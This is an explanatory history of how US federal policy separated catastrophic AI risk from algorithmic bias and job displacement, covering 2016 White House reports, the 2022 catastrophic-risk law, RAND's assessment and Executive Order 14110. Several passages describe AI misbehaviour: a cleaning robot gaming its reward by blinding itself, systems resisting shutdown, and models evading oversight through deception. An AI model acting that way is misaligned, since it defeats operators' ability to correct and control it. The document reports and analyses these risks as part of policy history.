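# How the US government came to treat catastrophic AI risk separately from bias and job loss

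## Three concerns about AI and how federal policy first sorted them

The United States government handles three concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) through separate documents and offices: that AI could help cause a catastrophe, that automated decisions treat some groups unfairly, and that machines take over people's jobs. It addressed catastrophe last, and since 2022 it has adopted legal definitions and thresholds for that risk, set up a testing centre, and assigned reviewers within the security agencies. None of these existed in 2016, when the Obama White House published its main reports on AI. The officials who wrote those reports knew about all three concerns but thought only bias and job loss called for action.

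### The vocabulary

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale or cripples vital systems. Hacking is a clear example. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing for policymakers, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim describe how AI tools speed up an attack, from scouting the target to writing the code that breaks in, and reduce the money and skill the attacker needs. Even a limited break-in can spread through connected networks and disrupt critical infrastructure.

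Existential risk, the chance of human extinction, is the gravest part of catastrophic risk. Here there are only scenarios to point to. A well-known one appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the work of the body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. People set a clever enough AI to design a better AI, the better one designs a better one still, and machines that nobody understands or controls end up running critical systems, with humans "extinct at worst". (Congress wrote its own definitions of catastrophic and existential risk into law in 2022.)

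Catastrophic risk has two main sources, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use AI to do harm, like the hacker above or someone building a biological weapon. In loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intent in ways people cannot stop or correct. The distinction matters for policy because a government can address misuse by asking who gets access to a system and what the system will help them do. Loss of control can cause harm that nobody wants, so a government has to examine the system's own behaviour.

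The council's 2016 report illustrates how that behaviour goes wrong with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. If its makers reward a cleaning robot for achieving a room free of messes, the robot might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. It would then satisfy the reward while the room stayed dirty. This is a nuisance in a living room, where the operator can unplug the robot. Loss of control is the worry that a far more capable system, with a goal just as badly specified, will be able to stop people from shutting it down.

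Algorithmic bias means automated decisions that treat groups of people unfairly. The recurring example at the White House's 2016 workshops was software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some judges used these scores in sentencing and bail hearings, and ProPublica journalists had presented evidence that one commercial tool's scores were racially biased.

A model can be biased even if its programmers are not. The National Science and Technology Council repeated an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a model to spot false names on user accounts. False names tend to be fanciful, so the model learns to treat a first name that occurs only once in the data as suspicious. This rule works across the whole population, but a small ethnic minority with its own stock of first names will also have many names that occur only once, and the model will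 flag real people as fakes. The error arises because the group is small, even though nobody treated its names differently and the data represented the population correctly.

Labour displacement means that workers lose jobs or pay because AI does their tasks. Driving was the standard example in 2016. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) estimated what share of jobs in each driving occupation automated vehicles would threaten, given the job's other tasks. The share was 80 to 100 percent for the 1.68 million drivers of heavy trucks, but 30 to 40 percent for school bus drivers, because someone must still look after the children. Including delivery, taxi, ride-sharing and other bus drivers, the report estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million of about 3.7 million jobs would be threatened or substantially altered. It warned that this figure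 left out new jobs and that the change might take decades.

These categories are conventions, and others divide the concerns differently. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, a 2024 catalogue of 28 concerns from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, includes bioweapons, superintelligence and runaway energy use under "catastrophic scenarios" but puts AI-enabled cyberattacks under safety and security. It also matches each concern to a remedy. For the risk that AI makes bioweapons easier to create, ITIF recommended general regulation that does not single out AI. It favored measures short of regulation for discrimination by AI, and no new policy for mass unemployment. Another think tank might choose different remedies, but how people sort the concerns influences which policies they choose.

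### What a federal document can compel

Four kinds of document recur in federal AI policy, and they differ a great deal in force.

- A statute, which Congress passes, can bind companies, states and federal agencies alike, within the limits of the Constitution. It can impose penalties, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it, it expires or a court strikes it down.
- An executive order binds federal agencies. It reaches private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it with a signature.
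- A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, tells agencies how to carry out laws and orders, for instance how to buy and use AI. Companies feel it mainly as suppliers to the government.
- A voluntary standard compels nobody, unless a statute, a regulator or a contract makes it a condition of something.

The government has long leaned towards voluntary standards in technology. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council restated the official preference for standards that are voluntary, led by industry and reached by consensus.

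A White House report ranks below all four. It can recommend actions, but an agency that ignores it breaks no rule. The three reports of 2016 are of this kind, so they are good evidence of officials' priorities but not of what anyone did afterward.

### Separate reports for bias and jobs

Of the three concerns, bias had the longest record in policy documents. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) on big data and privacy, officials warned that automated decisions could put certain groups at a disadvantage, "whether inadvertently or intentionally", and named housing, employment and credit as the areas to watch. Civil rights law already applied in these areas, so the government had to work out how a known kind of harm would appear in software rather than define a new one.

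The Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2016), whose subtitle includes "Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights", followed in May of that year. It presented case studies from credit and lending, hiring, higher education and criminal justice. Nextgov's *White House* (2016), a news article on the report, describes its central principle, "equal opportunity by design", and one of its examples. Lenders were starting to compute credit scores from new kinds of data, potentially including a person's location or social media use. More data meant more chances of error, and people with little experience of large institutions would hardly know how to get a mistake corrected. The report also described possible benefits, such as hiring software that could search specifically for skilled people from underrepresented groups.

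The subject also had an organised constituency. Wade Henderson, who led The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the largest American civil rights coalition, welcomed the report at once in *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). His coalition had joined with 13 other groups in 2014. No comparable group of voters or lawyers had organised around the worry about extinction.

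The White House deliberately covered jobs in a separate report. In October the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the economic questions were important but "best addressed by a separate White House working group", and recommended a follow-on report before the end of the year. The Executive Office of the President released that report on 20 December, a month before the administration left office. The president's chief economist, his science adviser and three other senior officials signed it, writing that "aggressive policy action" would be needed to help the Americans whom automation left worse off.

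Estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford produced the high figure by asking AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, who produced the low figure, objected that machines replace tasks, and that most occupations involve many tasks, so few occupations will disappear entirely. Under both estimates, low-paid workers were the most exposed. Using the Oxford method, the White House economists found that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure, compared with 4 percent of jobs paying over $40.

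They worried most about how badly people recover from losing a job. American workers displaced by earlier plant closures and relocations were still earning at least 10 percent less a decade or more later. So they proposed investing in AI, educating and training people for different work, and supporting workers during the transition through stronger unemployment insurance and new programmes such as wage insurance. Most of this needed money from Congress, and the incoming Congress and president were free to ignore it.

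### A few paragraphs on general AI

Catastrophic risk did not get its own paper, only a short passage in the October report's section on the current state of the field. There the National Science and Technology Council defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. All AI in 2016 was narrow, limited to specific tasks such as playing one game or translating one pair of languages, and the council saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. It described the scenario of machines designing better machines, noted that this was an old theme in science fiction that some influential industry leaders had recently revived, and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

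One reason was that the council's technology committee thought general AI was at least decades away, agreeing with what it took to be the consensus of industry experts. The history of AI forecasting supported its caution. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat humans at chess within ten years, and it took forty. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about twenty years ahead, whenever they were made. But that record is a reason to distrust any confident date, including a distant one. The committee's report also cites a survey of AI researchers in which half gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, then only 24 years away. The report fairly called these predictions "highly uncertain", but the committee's own forecast was highly uncertain too.

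The other reason mattered more because it would hold even if the dates were wrong. The committee argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. A government that learns to deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on what may come later builds the capacity it would need for the extreme case.

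This was a reasonable position in 2016. No system existed that anyone could usefully have tested for catastrophic abilities, and the council was right that fairness and safety have a common technical core. It treated them in a single chapter because engineers in both fields try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have prevented it. But the argument that the same policies are right whether or not the fear is justified covers only measures that are worth taking on ordinary grounds anyway. An agency that checks a hiring tool for bias does not learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and no privacy rule would lead anyone to look. Once a precaution makes sense only if catastrophe is a real possibility, the two sets of policies differ, and the government has to decide how seriously it takes the fear.

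The council still recommended some monitoring of progress toward general AI. It wanted its AI subcommittee to track milestones and report on them to senior officials, the government to watch progress abroad, and companies to tell the government when a milestone looked close. It also foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to monitor. One milestone that researchers proposed was a system that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then apply that skill to translating Chinese and French, or to writing poetry in Russian. Large language models have since more or less reached this milestone.

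Still, the recommendations clearly treated the three concerns differently. On fairness, the council told agencies to take extra care with AI that helps make decisions about individuals, and to review the terms of grants that fund such systems in states and cities. It commissioned a report on jobs that contained many spending proposals, but on general AI it only asked people to watch for developments.

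The December report made a very similar argument but reached the opposite conclusion. It acknowledged that most of its proposals "would be important regardless of AI-driven automation". The October report had treated a similar overlap with ordinary policy as a reason to do nothing special about general AI, but the December report still called for aggressive action on jobs. Displaced workers already existed, and economists had measured their lost wages.

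The October report discusses misuse separately, covering hacking and weapons in a closing chapter on international relations and security, where the tone is mostly hopeful. The National Science and Technology Council pointed to a contest that the Pentagon's research agency had held that August, in which autonomous programs found and repaired software flaws, and noted with approval that all the code those programs produced was now open for anyone to study. Officials now group misuse and loss of control together as catastrophic risk, but at the time they treated loss of control as speculation about the far future and AI hacking as mainly good news for defenders.

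### The National Security Commission on AI

Misuse became a higher priority with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in the defence authorisation act for 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was his deputy. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners presented AI as a matter of national survival in a contest with China. They warned that adversaries would use it for cyberattacks, disinformation and engineered pathogens, and they wanted a guarantee that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The report described AI in different terms from those the science advisers and economists had used in 2016, and it gave the defence and intelligence agencies a reason to treat dangerous AI as their responsibility.

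The commission saw the danger as coming mostly from other countries' AI, and its main remedy was for the United States to build its own faster. It asked for better testing so that the government could trust the systems it used. It did not propose that anyone examine private companies' general-purpose models before release, nor did it propose a separate programme on loss of control. It discussed civil rights chiefly as a limit on the security agencies' own use of AI, and workers chiefly as scarce technical talent. A 2026 Federation of American Scientists paper cited the commission on the benefits of AI in government and military work, but cited a different source on the possibility of systems that people cannot control.

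## The 2022 law on global catastrophic risk and the assessment it ordered

The National Security Commission on AI had written mainly for the defence and intelligence agencies. In December 2022 Congress assigned the subject to the government's disaster planners. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, required the Department of Homeland Security and its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the dangers that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction, and to plan how to keep Americans fed, sheltered and safe if a catastrophe came.

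The sponsors had wanted the White House in charge. According to ProPublica's summary, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate bill would have had the president set up a committee of agencies and make the assessment. A version that a House member filed with the House Rules Committee (2022) gave the committee of agencies two chairs, a senior representative of the president and a FEMA deputy. The final Act has no such committee and leaves the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator, who have no authority over the other departments whose help they need.

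### What counts as a global catastrophe

The Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events severe enough to "significantly harm or set back" civilisation worldwide. Congress set no threshold for deaths or dollar losses, so anyone applying the definition has to judge what counts as a setback to civilisation.

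The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for Homeland Security under the Act. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares the Act's definition with one from a paper for the United Nations disaster office, which sets the threshold at over 10 million deaths or over $10 trillion in damage. By that measure, the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 was a global catastrophe. Taken literally, so is cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year. The RAND team used the threshold as one of several measures. They interpreted the Act as being about events that could make civilisation collapse, including slow ones, such as harm building up as AI spreads through critical infrastructure.

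The Act never names AI. Its examples of global threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and threats, whether "intentional or accidental", that come from the "use and development of emerging technologies". That last category covers AI. Intentional threats include misuse, and accidental ones include at least some loss of control, since nobody intends to build a system that resists shutdown. The word "development" means the category also covers a model that causes harm inside the laboratory before its release. The RAND team took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and dealt with synthetic biology under pandemics.

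Algorithmic bias and labour displacement fall outside these definitions unless they become bad enough to damage civilisation as a whole. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants is unfair and possibly illegal, but it doesn't set back humanity. The Act therefore separates catastrophe from the other two concerns, though hardly on purpose, since Congress was writing about catastrophes of every kind, including those caused by AI and volcanoes.

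### Who has to do what, and by when

The Act lays out a sequence of duties, which run as follows in the U.S. Code and its notes.

1. The Secretary and the FEMA administrator coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They work with senior people from a long list of offices, among them the national security adviser, the FBI, NASA, the Geological Survey and the Commerce under secretary responsible for standards and technology.
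2. The Secretary sends a report to four committees of Congress within a year of 23 December 2022, and again every ten years.
3. The Secretary adds an annex to each of the government's interagency disaster plans, containing a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe.
4. The FEMA administrator leads an exercise to test the strategy, within a year of the annex.
5. The Secretary reports to Congress on how the exercise went, within a year of holding it. The Secretary also recommends what the country should do to prepare and what further powers agencies might need.

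Congress set a fixed due date only for the report, and it set no deadline for the annex. The deadline for the exercise runs from the completion of the annex, and the deadline for the follow-up report runs from the exercise, so neither falls due if the annex is never written.

The list of offices to consult is weak evidence of how Congress ranked jobs or bias. It omits the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, but it also omits the Department of Agriculture, even though the law is about keeping people fed.

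Congress asked that the report include experts' numerical estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It also asked for individual estimates for the most worrying threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", a forecast of whether risk would rise or fall over the next ten years, an explanation of the estimates' limitations, and suggestions for legislation.

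The annex is much more practical and has to cover food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation, health services and public safety. The planners must assume that several layers of infrastructure have failed, that state, local and tribal governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions are severe, because an ordinary disaster plan relies on a working state government next door and on the National Guard. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), first published three months after the Act passed, is one of the plans that should have gained an annex.

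The planning duties also have a lower threshold than the assessment. They apply to a "catastrophic incident", which Congress defined as any natural or man-made disaster with extraordinary casualties, damage, evacuations or disruption in the affected area. A long national blackout would qualify even if it had little effect on other countries. The plans should therefore cover a catastrophic incident caused by an AI system, or by someone using one, even if it doesn't threaten civilisation.

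### Six hazards side by side

The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a federally funded research centre that RAND runs for it. RAND, whose influence on AI policy is disputed, announced the result on 31 October 2024 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), about ten months after the report to Congress was due.

The RAND team ran structured keyword searches through research databases, read the unclassified literature on each hazard, and summarised the hazard's likelihood, consequences and causes, and what might reduce it. They did no experiments and built no new forecasting model. The table gives the likelihoods and the quality of evidence that Willis and colleagues found.

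| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 metres across (destroys a city): every 100 years. About 300 metres (a country): every 100,000 years. About 3,000 metres (global): every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear record of past eruptions, with gaps; global effects less certain |
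| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; above 4°C, less than 1 percent | Good near-term forecasts, weaker ones for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80 percent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemics | Natural ones becoming more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
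| AI | No estimate | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The volcano row is an example of a usable estimate. Very large eruptions leave deposits, so geologists can count them over a long period and calculate a rate. RAND gives the annual chance as 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the rate holds steady, the chance of at least one such eruption in the 30 years Congress asked about is 1 − (1 − 0.000067)³⁰, or about 0.2 percent (one in 500). A planner can compare this risk with other dangers and decide how much to spend on it.

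Nobody can do this for AI, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The likelihood of nuclear war is also hard to estimate, as the very wide range in the table shows, but physicists know what a warhead does to a city. For AI, analysts lack a sound estimate of either the likelihood or the consequences. The RAND team called this deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces interact, what probabilities to assign them, or how to value the possible outcomes.

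The assessment also gave other reasons why AI risk is hard to quantify. Much of the danger it attributed to AI comes from making other catastrophes more likely, so any figure for AI would include the uncertainty about nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The danger also depends on choices people haven't made yet about how carefully to build AI systems and where to use them, whereas policy doesn't affect how often supervolcanoes erupt.

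The team concluded that human activity had been raising overall global catastrophic risk and would probably keep raising it over the next decade. They expected the risk from volcanoes and asteroids to stay level or fall. They thought the risk from AI might increase but could not say by how much. Congress had asked for a cumulative estimate, but their summary has no combined figure for all six hazards, and they explained in the report why they did not focus on probabilities.

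### What RAND concluded about AI

The AI chapter, by Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, treats AI chiefly as something that makes existing dangers worse, such as nuclear war. Kalra and Lathrop consider it unlikely that a badly designed system would launch a nuclear weapon by itself. It is easier to imagine a leader believing a decision-support system that wrongly reports an incoming strike. A government might also start a war because it wrongly trusts its AI to find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles.

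The evidence on pandemics is weaker than it first appears. The best-known example in the chapter is a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI meant for drug discovery look for toxic molecules instead, and it proposed new ones for chemical weapons. But chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the experiment is relevant to pandemics only by analogy. The chapter also notes that someone would still have to make the substance, which takes equipment and skill.

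AI could also destabilise economies, governments and infrastructure. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in new software. Faster, more widely used systems could do more damage before anyone stepped in. The RAND team thought the chance of such failures growing into a global catastrophe would depend mostly on how fragile and interconnected the systems around the AI were. They found "simply inadequate evidence" that AI's effect on existing dangers would lead to global catastrophic risk within the 30 years they considered.

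They were harsher on the idea that AI could take control from humanity. They called the likelihood of this happening within a century unknowable. They saw no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years and described the scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

This sounds more reassuring than it should, because a literature with hardly any data on a question can't show whether the risk is low or high. Willis and colleagues themselves call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing one of its main forms for three decades.

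The RAND assessment did report survey estimates. In 2022 the median estimate among 559 machine learning researchers was a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for instance human extinction. An identical survey in 2016 had given the same figure, and a similar one in 2019 gave 2 percent. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, within the 30 years RAND was assessing. Many of those participants had studied existential risk, and people who choose that field probably worry more than most. The surveys provide the expert estimates Congress had asked for, but not physical evidence of the kind that volcanic ash provides for eruptions.

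The team's advice on reducing the risk was fairly broad. It included building safe and secure systems, keeping humans in charge of decisions in high-risk areas, monitoring systems after release, being able to roll them back, and pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. Although the report was about catastrophe, the team did not leave bias out entirely. Citing the voluntary framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, they listed fairness, with harmful biases managed, among the traits of trustworthy AI. They also observed that the usual definitions of existential risk ignore who gets hurt, and that vulnerable communities would probably suffer most in many catastrophes.

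Under response and recovery, the assessment states that nothing is applicable to AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. This is awkward because most of the Act's planning duties concern response and recovery.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach in the same year. It argued that a threat needs only to be plausible to deserve a plan, and used scenarios to find where the government would fail. In one, a company lets its AI do most of its research, and the system becomes steadily more capable and harder to oversee. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in the government to tell. A hotline staffed by people who understand the problem would help. The paper also recommended inspectors inside AI companies, an AI emergency response unit, agreed triggers for emergency plans, and regular drills. The scenarios are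 invented and aren't evidence of how likely such threats are, but they show that some preparation is possible without settling that question.

### What the Act leaves alone

The Act does not require AI developers to do anything, such as test their models, report accidents or allow government inspections. The Act also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

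The 2022 Act treats AI as a natural hazard, something for officials to study in advance and clean up after. That approach makes sense for asteroids, which people don't create. But the most capable AI systems come from a small number of known companies, and a government worried about what they might build could ask them for information or impose conditions on them, as later bills in Congress proposed.

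The ten-year cycle is also too slow for AI. Counting from the original deadline, the next report is due in December 2033. The odds of a supereruption will hardly have changed by then, but a judgment about AI based on papers from 2024 and earlier goes out of date quickly. The Act does not require anyone to revise it sooner.

### No sign of follow-up in 2025 or 2026

There is no public sign that Homeland Security or FEMA has written the annex or held the exercise. Agencies don't publish every plan, so they may have done some of this work without disclosing it. The requirement was still in the U.S. Code as of 22 September 2026.

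The assessment's status is also somewhat unclear. Homeland Security published it, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), but there is no obvious public record that the department formally sent it to the four committees. RAND's text also carries the standard disclaimer that the results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion or policy.

FEMA's own future is meanwhile uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) reports that President Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its current form and wants states to do more of its work. A review council he created delivered its final report on 7 May 2026, proposing significant changes to FEMA's disaster assistance and grants. Bills in Congress range from making FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it.

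According to the same analysts, FEMA does much of its work under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, which covers natural disasters and, whatever the cause, fires, floods and explosions that the president has declared an emergency or major disaster. An AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals and water systems might not clearly qualify. FEMA could still help, because the president or the Secretary can ask it to coordinate the response to other incidents, and by 2024 they were doing so often enough that Congress held a hearing about it. But the 2022 Act assigns the catastrophe exercise to the FEMA administrator by title, so if Congress abolishes the agency, it will also have to decide who, if anyone, takes over the exercise.

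## The 2023 executive order and its test for dangerous models

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required nothing of the companies that build AI. The White House began by securing voluntary commitments from seven of them on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an archived copy of the announcement, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said they were already working on an executive order.

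The companies' main promise was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its flaws. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to pay particular attention to five areas:

- whether a model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- hacking, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
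- what a model can do once it has access to other systems and tools, including physical machinery
- whether a model can copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The list therefore included both bias and bioweapons, but not job loss. Workers came up only in the last of the eight commitments, where the companies promised to support education and training that would help people "prosper from the benefits of AI".

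The commitments that concerned particular models covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2. The red-teaming promise therefore applied to no model then on the market. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, Centre for the Governance of AI) describes this explicit focus on frontier models as one of the announcement's notable features. But nobody defined "more powerful", so each company could decide for itself whether its next model was in scope. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments also called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

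### Separate sections for separate concerns

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Its opening paragraph mentions discrimination, displaced workers and risks to national security in a single sentence, but each concern then has its own section, with its own agencies and tools.

| Concern | Section of the order | Offices with the main tasks | Main tools |
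|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 4, safety and security | Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Defense | Compulsory reports from developers, testing guidelines, government test facilities, studies of weapons risks |
| Job loss | 6, workers | Labor, Council of Economic Advisers | Two reports to the president, best practices for employers, guidance on pay |
| Bias | 7, civil rights | Justice, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Agriculture | Coordinated enforcement of existing law, guidance on hiring, housing and public benefits |

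The order's sections match these concerns only roughly. Section 4 also covered labelling AI-generated images and stopping AI from producing child sexual abuse material. These measures address serious harms, but not catastrophes in the sense of the 2022 Act. Bias came up again in later sections on health care and education.

The president told an agency outright to impose new duties on private companies only in section 4. This is weaker evidence of his priorities than it seems, because landlords, lenders and employers already had to obey civil rights law, while no such body of law existed for dangerous AI models. In section 7, he therefore mostly told agencies to explain how civil rights law applied to software. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, had 180 days to issue guidance on how tenant-screening systems might violate the Fair Housing Act.

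Biden also had less power over some of the regulators that mattered most for bias. The order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators, so he could only "encourage" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to have lenders check their models for bias.

Workers got the weakest tools of the three. The Secretary of Labor had to report on how well existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, could support people who lost their jobs to AI, and to identify options for strengthening that support, including new legislation. The department also had to write best practices for employers, which no employer had to follow. (What agencies did under the sections on workers and civil rights belongs to the history of those policies.)

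The order still gave the three concerns a shared coordinating body, the White House AI Council. Its 28 named members, not counting the chair, included the Secretary of Labor, the director of the Gender Policy Council and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. However, different parts of the government worked on each concern and used different powers to do so.

Much of section 4 was about weapons. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could produce information that posed a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. Homeland Security had to assess how people might misuse AI to make such weapons, and the Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies.

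One of the more practical measures applied to sales of synthetic DNA rather than to AI models. A person who wants to build a pathogen may need to buy synthetic DNA, and the supplier can check both the sequence and the customer before selling it. The president's science office had to write a framework for this screening, and agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to make their grant recipients buy from suppliers that followed it. Screening would help even if a model had already given someone dangerous instructions.

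### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The president used a new legal category, the dual-use foundation model, to identify the models that worried him. A model belonged to it if it met all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learned from raw material (by predicting the next word of a text, say) without needing people to label examples.
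- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy's security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it so that it did.

The last condition came with three non-exhaustive examples. The first was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. This example is about how much the model adds to what an amateur could do alone. A model useful only to trained virologists would not fit it, though it might still meet the general condition.

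The second example was a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. In 2016, officials had described programs that find software flaws as mostly useful to defenders. Under the 2023 order, a model with the same ability could be classified as a security risk.

The third danger was a model that could evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". This is narrower than loss of control in general. A system that hides its abilities from testers would qualify, but one that does harm openly, because its makers gave it a badly specified goal, fits the wording less well. The order also assigned less work on this danger. Section 4 has subsections on hacking and CBRN weapons, with deadlines and lead agencies, but none on loss of control.

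A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. A chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refused would still count. This makes sense because safeguards can fail, and the order warned that other people may be able to remove them when a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters).

The definition mentions neither bias nor job loss.

### The reporting duty

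The president told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. The act allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can contribute to defence.

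A developer had to give the government ongoing reports on its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers. The reports also had to cover who owned and held the model's weights, how the developer guarded them, the results of red-team tests, and what the developer had done to improve safety.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, finding and exploiting software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list nearly matched the one in the July promise, but it left out bias and discrimination. NIST could have brought them back in, because the order's general definition of red-teaming still mentioned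 "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Even so, the part of the promise that the order made compulsory was about catastrophe.

Companies only had to give the government information. They did not need a licence to train a model or permission to release it, and the government gained no power to stop them if the test results were alarming. Separately, owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

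Section 4 also covered foreign customers, under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person rented their computers to train a large model that could help with hacking.

### The thresholds, with two worked examples

The definition depends on what a model can do, but the duty applied to companies that had only planned their training. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own:

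- for any model, training that used more than 10²⁶ operations
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10²³ operations
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, with the machines in one data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits a second

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The model thresholds apply to the total number of operations used in training, known as training compute, while the cluster threshold applies to how many operations the cluster can perform per second.

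To see where a particular model falls, a common rule of thumb is to multiply its parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. Suppose a model has 405 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

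6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is a bit over a third of the American threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. With the same number of parameters, the model would have reached the threshold at about 41 trillion training tokens. It is well above the European Union's threshold, though, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Heim and Koessler also found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, developers whose largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the American threshold about eight months later.

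The second example is a cluster exactly at the threshold. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the cluster achieves 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

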